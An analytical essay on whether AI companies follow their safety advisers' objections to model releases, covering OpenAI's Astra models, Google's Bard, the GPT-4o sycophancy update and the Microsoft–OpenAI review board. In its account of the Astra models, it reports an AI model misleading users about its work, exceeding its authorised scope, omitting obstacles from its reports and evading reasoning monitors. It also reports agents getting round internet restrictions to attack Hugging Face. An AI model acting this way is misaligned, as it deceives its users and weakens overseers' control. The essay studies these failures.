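OpenAI writes in the system card that an internal report on the safeguards informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision that these safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, so the company did not bypass the group. The sentence most naturally means that the SAG supported the launch, perhaps with conditions, but the full report and the recommendation are not public. If the SAG and leadership agreed, the launch decision is not evidence that leadership deferred to the group. Any influence would have come earlier, when the SAG judged the model's capability or asked for safeguards that leadership would not otherwise have built.

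It is harder to confirm that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) cleared Astra, and its clearance should count as unverified unless minutes or a statement from the committee confirm it. OpenAI's statement of 1 September mentions neither the SSC nor the SAG, and the system card's sentence on the launch decision names only the SAG and leadership. The SSC may well have discussed a model this important, but the framework gives the committee oversight of leadership's decisions without requiring its approval before a launch.

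OpenAI could have chosen less burdensome safeguards if it wanted only to look careful. Constantin put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing, and OpenAI describes the cost of monitoring customers' use as significant. Amelia Glaese, the vice president overseeing safety work, warned that the extra measures might also "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" by customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

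It is less clear what OpenAI would have done without the finding. The company says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced an earlier launch date that outsiders could compare with 3 September.

### Other explanations for the Astra delay

The Hugging Face break-in is the most serious rival explanation for the delay. Astra took no part in it, but OpenAI afterwards paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger training runs for future versions until 28 August. Part of the delay would therefore have happened even if Astra had scored poorly on every cyber test. The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities also called for some of the same safeguards, such as isolated test environments and closer monitoring, so nobody can attribute each safeguard to one cause.

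The break-in at Hugging Face is a weaker explanation for the measures against malicious users. OpenAI's own agents had exceeded their limits there without any customer asking them to, so training Astra to refuse attackers' requests and watching high-risk accounts more closely would have done little to prevent it. These measures fit the August finding better, although OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February.

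Public pressure may have affected how OpenAI presented the pause. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had a reason to release a new flagship model quickly to impress investors, but also a reason to wait, because another break-in would alarm them.

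OpenAI also had a legal reason to wait, because launching Astra without the promised safeguards after declaring it Critical would have been a legal risk under California's SB 53. This gave the advisers' finding more force than an ordinary warning. The same risk could tempt a company to avoid the Critical label, but OpenAI applied it.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, went on sale. The company had planned to launch the new model in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It is therefore much clearer what would have happened without restraint than it was for the first Astra.

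Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both. In practice, it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on without checking with them and used outside tools and services when this could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, which cites an interview Jain gave to the Wall Street Journal.

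The two faults came with improvements. GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less "lazy", or less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An agent that keeps trying to get around obstacles will finish more jobs, but some of those obstacles are intentional limits on what it may do.

Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had raised the problem of scope four weeks before the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over it. The Straits Times reported that on 1 September Jain told journalists that models should "know your bounds" and that drawing the line could be complicated. Jain was describing a general standard, not making a recommendation about GPT-6.1 Astra, and did not mention that model.

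Jain's part in the decision is also unclear. Jain may have recommended dropping the model, made the decision on Altman's behalf or only explained it to the press. The evidence of the faults came from OpenAI's own researchers, but no recommendation from them or from the SAG is public. Altman may have deferred to them or reached the same view himself. The record consists mainly of Jain's statement and interview, which both serve the company's interests.

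Jain's remarks also don't make clear what happened to the model inside OpenAI. Jain said the company wants models to be safe both internally and with customers but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model that fails the test for public release can therefore still be in use by staff. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later versions, so it did not lose all the work on GPT-6.1 Astra.

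### Scrutiny, quality and a substitute on sale

OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developers' conference, where a new Astra would have attracted a lot of attention. The company had just halted training of its most powerful models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions, though it called Astra a separate case. Announcing an agent known to exceed its instructions would still have been awkward that week, because a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June.

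This scrutiny may have given the advisers' evidence more weight. After a summer of incidents, Altman probably thought the risk was higher, even before seeing the test results, than he would have in the spring. The same results could then have been enough to stop a launch. In that case, both the researchers' evidence and the public pressure would have been necessary. An investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated similar results before July to separate the two effects.

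Product quality is just as hard to rule out as a motive. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, such as which tests it skipped when repairing a program, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held the model back. Because these are faults in both safety and quality, OpenAI may have dropped the model for commercial reasons and truthfully cited safety. However, the model was better in several ways that customers would have noticed, which is evidence against a commercial motive.

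OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson promised that more would follow soon. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, and OpenAI announced the specialised GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale by mid-November, so OpenAI had withheld the strongest model of the 6.1 series but not the whole series.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after cancelling the release of the version planned before it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that developers paid 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. The original Astra stayed on sale throughout the delay, but OpenAI may still have lost some business, because it was competing with Anthropic for corporate customers. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI had postponed its own listing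 to the next year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra makes it harder to tell how firm the September standard was. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes from the new system card that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. If OpenAI required a new Astra to report its work at least as well as the old one, GPT-6.2 appears not to have met that standard.

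On a more favourable reading, GPT-6.2's omissions may have been milder than GPT-6.1's, or OpenAI may have objected mainly to GPT-6.1's combination of poor reporting and a tendency to exceed its scope. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to compare the two decisions fairly. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the fault in GPT-6.2 and said it was investigating the cause, but only seven weeks earlier it had given the same kind of fault as a reason not to release GPT-6.1.

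OpenAI also set stricter default limits on risky cyber requests after GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts in a test using recently disclosed flaws in browser software, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reported that the company admitted GPT-6.2 was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Only a smaller, separately approved group was to get a version with fewer refusals. This was a real sacrifice of quality, but customers who needed help with security may have been able to buy GPT-6 Cyber, which had gone on sale 12 days earlier. That would have reduced the sales OpenAI lost by limiting GPT-6.2.

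### Restraint at Anthropic and Meta

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, including filters against dangerous requests and better protection for the model's weights. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Its policy at the time put the burden of proof on those who thought a model was below a threshold.

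Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these stronger safeguards. Public pressure, the law and the company's finances were the same for both models, so the different treatment must have had something to do with the models themselves, and the technical assessment is the obvious explanation. The decision also came before California's law took effect and before the incidents of 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive shared the decision, but Anthropic's announcement does not show whether they disagreed at first. The company still launched the larger model, so following the assessment did not mean giving up its sales.

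In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI later restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions in the same way, but Anthropic restricted the whole model. A limited release also saves computing capacity and lets a company advertise a powerful model without serving millions of users. These advantages make the decision weaker evidence of the advisers' influence, though they do not show that the security reason was false. A draft plan for a general release, dated before the security tests, would make that evidence much stronger.

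Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The example supported his argument that companies could restrain themselves and his suggestion that the whole industry did not need to slow down. His account is evidence of the delay, but poor evidence that technical advice caused it. Outsiders would need to know who raised the concerns, when Meta had planned to launch the model and what it changed during the delay to judge whether advice was the cause.

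### What the cases have in common

The table compares the main cases on four features that might make it easier for a leader to accept a technical objection.

| Case | Threshold set beforehand? | Partial release? | Who explained the decision? | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for cyber capability | Yes, for advanced cyber functions | OpenAI, with Glaese and Jain | Under a month after the first warning, plus lasting monitoring costs |
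| GPT-6.1 Astra | A "bar" for behaviour, not a capability threshold | None announced | Jain | Seven weeks, with the older Astra on sale |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes, for help with weapons | No, a general release with stronger safeguards | Anthropic | No announced delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Yes, for selected organisations | Anthropic | Sales to the general public |
| Muse | Unclear | Unclear | Zuckerberg | Unclear |

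A threshold set beforehand seems to help most when the evidence is uncertain. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4, each company acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Without a written rule, a chief executive could easily have treated the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. A company can also stop a release without such a threshold, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the standard is then easier to relax for the next model.

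A company can reduce the risk of criminals misusing a model by choosing who gets access. This does much less against a model that exceeds its instructions on its own, because it may do so even for a trustworthy customer. That may be why OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra but dropped GPT-6.1. OpenAI could still have run a small, closely monitored trial of GPT-6.1, and it has not explained whether it considered one.

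A decision is easier to examine later when a named safety executive has explained it. Jain publicly gave two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1, so critics could check whether GPT-6.2 had the same faults. But Jain's name in a press statement is little evidence of who had the power to decide, because Jain would have been the natural person to explain the decision even if Altman had made it alone.

Waiting did the companies little harm, and this is the hardest feature of these cases to interpret. OpenAI had an older Astra to sell, and Anthropic could launch Opus 4 without an announced delay. Leaders may accept technical advice mainly when following it does little harm to the company, or companies may be more willing to publicise delays that hurt them little. The monitoring of Astra and the restriction of Mythos Preview probably hurt the companies most. Neither forced a company to go without a flagship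 product while a competitor sold a better one, so these cases don't show whether an adviser could persuade a company to do that.

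## Releases that went ahead against or around advice

Companies rarely announce that they released a system against their advisers' recommendation. Outsiders learn about such cases mostly from unnamed employees and court testimony, although OpenAI once published an account of its own mistake. An executive may read the advice and reject it, but advice can also fail before it reaches her. The table uses the imagined launch to show five ways this happens.

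| How the advice fails | In the imagined launch | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled | The chief executive reads the safety lead's request to wait and launches on Monday anyway | A recommendation and a decision against it |
| Bypassed | She signs the launch before the review group has met | No review where the rules required one |
| Softened | A manager deletes the request to wait before passing on the memo | Two versions of the memo |
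| Outweighed | She takes his doubts seriously but trusts good ratings from trial customers more | Both sets of evidence, perhaps with her reasons |
| Unanswered | He writes that the monitor isn't working, and she replies that the launch is on Monday | A warning with no reply to its substance |

A single release can fit several rows, and companies and their critics often disagree about which one applies. The remedy depends on the row, so a rule requiring the chief executive to explain every override would not stop a manager from removing an objection before it reaches the chief executive.

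### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into products such as the search engine Bing. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review models. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that they had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. GPT-4 was among the models they had reviewed in this way.

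Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the DSB, its joint board with OpenAI, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, which relayed an investigation by the New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

It is unclear who at OpenAI gave that advice. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. It also reports that Sam Altman failed to mention the test at a board meeting, which would be a failing only if he knew about it. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after the meeting. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

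Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that they had. In 2023 it had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models, and that the results had helped it prepare the new Bing. Useful results are a reason to run tests, but they do not explain why this one could not wait for the DSB. Even if a limited trial is not a "first release", as Microsoft might argue, this one exposed members of the public to the model's faults. A laboratory can avoid this dispute by requiring a review before anyone outside the company uses a model.

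Complaints from users in India could also have served as a warning about Bing's chatbot. According to Fortune (2023), these users appear to have encountered its faults months before February 2023, when the New York Times published a conversation in which the chatbot told a columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. It is unclear whether the users in India had the GPT-4 version. If the Deployment Safety Board had been overseeing the trial, somebody would have been responsible for reading their complaints before the wider launch.

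*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best-known claim about the DSB comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

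Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described what seems to be the same episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and the lawyer's opinion supposedly came from an executive called Jason Kwon. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever's answers when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about this in October 2025. He said that Murati had supplied all the screenshots in that part of the memo, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on the review, but later realised his knowledge was second-hand.

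So the two witnesses amount to one source. Murati has first-hand knowledge of what Altman told her, but Kwon would be a better witness to his own advice. If the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, there was no bypass, though Altman may have tried to arrange one. The DSB's record of the model would show whether it did, but that record is not public.

Musk's lawyers wanted to win their case, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati now runs a rival company too. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, as Khaleej Times'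 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. She was therefore probably not testifying only to hurt him.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misreported legal advice.

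Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released in 2022 without any real communication with the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence needs support from someone else.

A laboratory can prevent disputes like the one over GPT-4 Turbo with very little effort if its engineers refuse to put a model into service until they have either the review group's decision or a written exemption signed by the person who granted it. Murati could then have checked whether Kwon had signed an exemption, instead of having only Altman's word.

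### What happened to the objection to Bard

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and became more willing to take risks.

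Jen Gennai led the group that reviewed products against Google's ethical principles. That month, before the group assessed Bard, she told her staff that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Products still needed 100% for child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness at launch.

One employee who tried Bard reported that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving could kill somebody. In February a colleague wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

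In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Bard, and accounts of her response differ. Bloomberg's sources say she overruled their risk evaluation. According to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), the New York Times' sources say she altered the document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided on a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She also told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed.

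If the decision was Gennai's, she overruled her reviewers. She says senior leaders made it, in which case they could have overridden the reviewers' recommendation only if it reached them. Her statements leave open whether she removed it. She could have added risks and deleted the recommendation in the same edit, and her view of the reviewers' role would have given her a reason to do so. Her account does contradict the claim that she played down the risks. Comparing the two versions of the document would show what she changed.

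An executive cannot tell from a list of risks alone whether the reviewers thought the product was fit to launch. A reviewer who wrote "The model gives dangerous diving advice" might have wanted a warning label or might have wanted to stop the release. There is a reasonable case for keeping recommendations on whether to launch out of a risk evaluation, because a reviewer who knows Bard's faults may not know what safeguards the engineers have planned or the consequences of a delay. But Gennai could have left the recommendation in and attached a note explaining why she disagreed, so that the leaders had both her judgement and the reviewers'.

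Google said it had released Bard with "significant caution and limits", and some employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. A limited launch is a real safeguard. Calling the product an experiment is a weaker one, because the label does not reduce the danger to someone who trusts a wrong answer about diving. Bloomberg's sources say leaders chose the label because they expected the public to forgive an experiment's faults.

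Two employees also told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most Google products were almost entirely voluntary. A team that expected an objection could skip the review without breaking any rule. Ethics staff had come to think it was futile to speak up, so the number of written objections at Google in 2023 would have been a poor measure of how many people had doubts.

### Expert testers against user ratings

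On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of how it decided to release the update.

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence before the launch. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users, and only these tests could block a launch. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

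The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but launched it because users had liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

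Critics give much the same account in harsher terms. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, and ISPR's *Perils of presence* accuses OpenAI of seemingly overriding its experts in favour of a larger group of ordinary users. As far as the record shows, the testers reported a feeling and did not ask for a delay, so "outweighed" describes the decision better than "overridden". Executives will usually follow a measured result over a vague doubt.

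The fault lay in OpenAI's use of the same kind of user ratings to train the model and, in part, to judge it. The update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. If users enjoy flattery, they will push the model towards it in training and then approve of the result in the A/B test, so the test could not provide an independent check.

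Testers' vague doubts about an update can deserve more weight than a precise measurement that cannot detect the fault. In a hypothetical example, one update in ten is sycophantic, and trial users approve of 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others. Because users prefer the sycophantic updates, a favourable A/B test raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of others, regardless of what users think, their unease about an update that users liked raises that chance to 40%.

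OpenAI could undo its decision quickly. It watched users' reactions for two days, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the new version. Delaying the release would have done little harm by comparison, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

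After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback.

OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions is the important one, because a new test for sycophancy won't catch other problems. Testers might next notice that a model has become subtly discouraging, and nobody will have a test for that. OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be before it acts, or who decides when testers disagree. Its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over the model's behaviour fits the new rule, but that model had also done worse in formal evaluations. A launch delayed on testers' doubts alone would be better evidence that OpenAI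 kept the promise.

### A warning that got a reply about the schedule

In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who saw the messages, reported the exchange in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations during testing.

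The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly inaccurate, since the executives did reply. But they replied about the schedule, when the employees had asked about monitoring. If an executive thought the existing monitoring was good enough, or too expensive to improve, she could have said so, and the employees could then have argued with her.

Other employees raised concerns for months and asked about weaknesses in the software that managed day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly, according to DT Next. Outsiders had similar experiences. In July the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle, another outside researcher, said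 his report on a flaw made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes all such reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns and acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers had found. He also said that it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some development. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason to be careful. But the newspaper saw the emails, and Pusateri did not dispute their contents in his published remarks. Without the full exchange, outsiders cannot tell whether the executives also sent a more substantive answer.

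The report does not establish that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack. Pachocki said no monitor was running because OpenAI had underestimated the model. That may be true, but if staff had already warned that monitoring was inadequate, that was not the only reason. The executives may also have discounted the warning because they underestimated the model.

The two employees objected to tests rather than a public launch, but their case still bears on release decisions because the executives said they pressed on because of the release date. Tests also produce the evidence that advisers later use. If nobody watches a model at work, reviewers may see a high score without learning that the model broke its limits to get it. In September, a retrospective review at OpenAI found previously unnoticed cases of unauthorised internet access, so anyone who had reviewed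 those models did so without knowing about that access. A sufficiently capable model can also harm people outside the company before it is released.

It is also unclear whether the warning reached the right person. Employees told the Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily decisions about security and that Altman was not closely involved. If the Safety Advisory Group never saw the emails, it could not have considered them when it assessed the models. A laboratory could assign each warning about testing to a named person, set a deadline for a written answer, and attach unanswered warnings to the report that reviewers read before a launch. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for staff who use a company's anonymous channel, but not for those who simply email an executive.

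### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

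Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test, without proper oversight, models it knew were dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the office also complains that the company has not answered detailed questions about such incidents. Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards.

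The lawsuit could matter to advisers even if California loses. Bonta has to support the claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and written warnings from staff are an obvious source of evidence about what executives knew. OpenAI could answer that knowing about a gap in monitoring is different from knowing that a model would attack another company. A ruling on that point would give executives a reason to answer warnings carefully. But the lawsuit might also lead lawyers to advise staff to put fewer warnings in writing.

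### The case for overriding an adviser

Executives have good reason not to follow every objection, because advisers can be wrong. OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2 after holding back its larger versions in 2019, though the delay may have helped prevent it. The reviewers who wanted to stop Bard had seen real faults, but neither Bloomberg nor Business Insider reported that anyone had been hurt by following Bard's advice. Both were writing within weeks of the launch, too early to show that the reviewers were mistaken.

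Delay has drawbacks for users as well as for the company. Some Google employees wanted to release new technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it faster. The Decoder similarly defended Microsoft's decision to launch Bing's chatbot despite its oddities, arguing that large models can realise their benefits only if companies develop them together with society. Altman and Pachocki have argued that broad access to AI lets more people help build defences against its dangers.

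This is a fair argument for releasing a model that could do only minor harm, provided that somebody collects what users learn. The complaints from India suggest that this may not happen. The argument is weak when a model's first serious failure could be a catastrophe. It also doesn't justify leaving out a monitor, since monitoring is one way a company learns from use.

Somebody also has to settle disagreements among advisers. Only some of OpenAI's testers thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong, and Google's staff were divided over Bard. A chief executive can't follow all the advisers when they disagree, and if any one of them could stop a launch, the most cautious adviser would decide every release.

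The public record exaggerates how often overrides go wrong, because bad outcomes prompt investigations, while people rarely tell journalists about a warning that was ignored and proved mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that executives override 100 objections and six of these releases end badly. If journalists hear about five of those six and two of the 94 that went well, readers will know of seven overrides, five of which (71%) failed, although the true failure rate is 6%.

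Companies could correct this impression by publishing their successful overrides, but they would have to admit that they had overridden an adviser. They also have a reason to hide failures that nobody outside has noticed, such as a model that gave bad advice for a month, and this makes the public record look better than it should. A board can get a more accurate picture than the public by listing every override of the past two years before anyone checks how the releases turned out.

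### Telling a reasonable override from a negligent one

Luck affects how overriding advice turns out, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was negligent. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that avoids this problem. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If the precaution would only reduce the danger, its burden is compared with the reduction in expected harm.

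Suppose the imagined agent has a 3% chance of causing a failure that would cost $1 billion, an expected harm of $30 million. The safety lead asks for a monitor that would delay the launch at a cost of $2 million and reduce the chance of failure to 1%. Refusing would be negligent, because the monitor would reduce the expected harm by $20 million. If he instead asks for a three-month study that would cost $90 million and reduce the chance only to 2%, the company could reasonably refuse, because the study would reduce the expected harm by only $10 million. He is equally right about the danger in both cases, so an investigator should ask exactly what the adviser requested, and count outsiders' losses as well as the company's.

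These numbers are seldom available, but how an executive made the decision gives some indication of whether the override was reasonable. She should have seen the adviser's objection in his own words. Google's senior leaders could hardly have reasonably overridden a recommendation that somebody had removed. Her reason should also address the objection. "Users liked it" was a weak answer to a doubt about GPT-4o's manner, but it was an answer. "We have to release on time" doesn't answer a warning that nobody is watching the tests, unless the executive has also considered how much danger the gap creates and what closing it would take. By one estimate, OpenAI's later monitoring takes about a fifth of its computing, so an honest comparison might not have been easy.

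Before dismissing an adviser's doubt, the person deciding on a release should look for an easier way to address it. OpenAI, for example, could have asked its uneasy testers to spend three more days working out what bothered them while users kept the existing version of GPT-4o. She should also know how she would reverse the release. An update to a hosted model is easier to defend than a release of weights because it is easier to reverse.

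Before Monday, the imagined chief executive could write one page that quotes the safety lead's request, gives her reason for refusing it, and names the event that would make her switch the agent off, such as the agent using a customer's password even once outside its task. The board's safety committee should receive the page the same day, before anyone knows how the launch will turn out.
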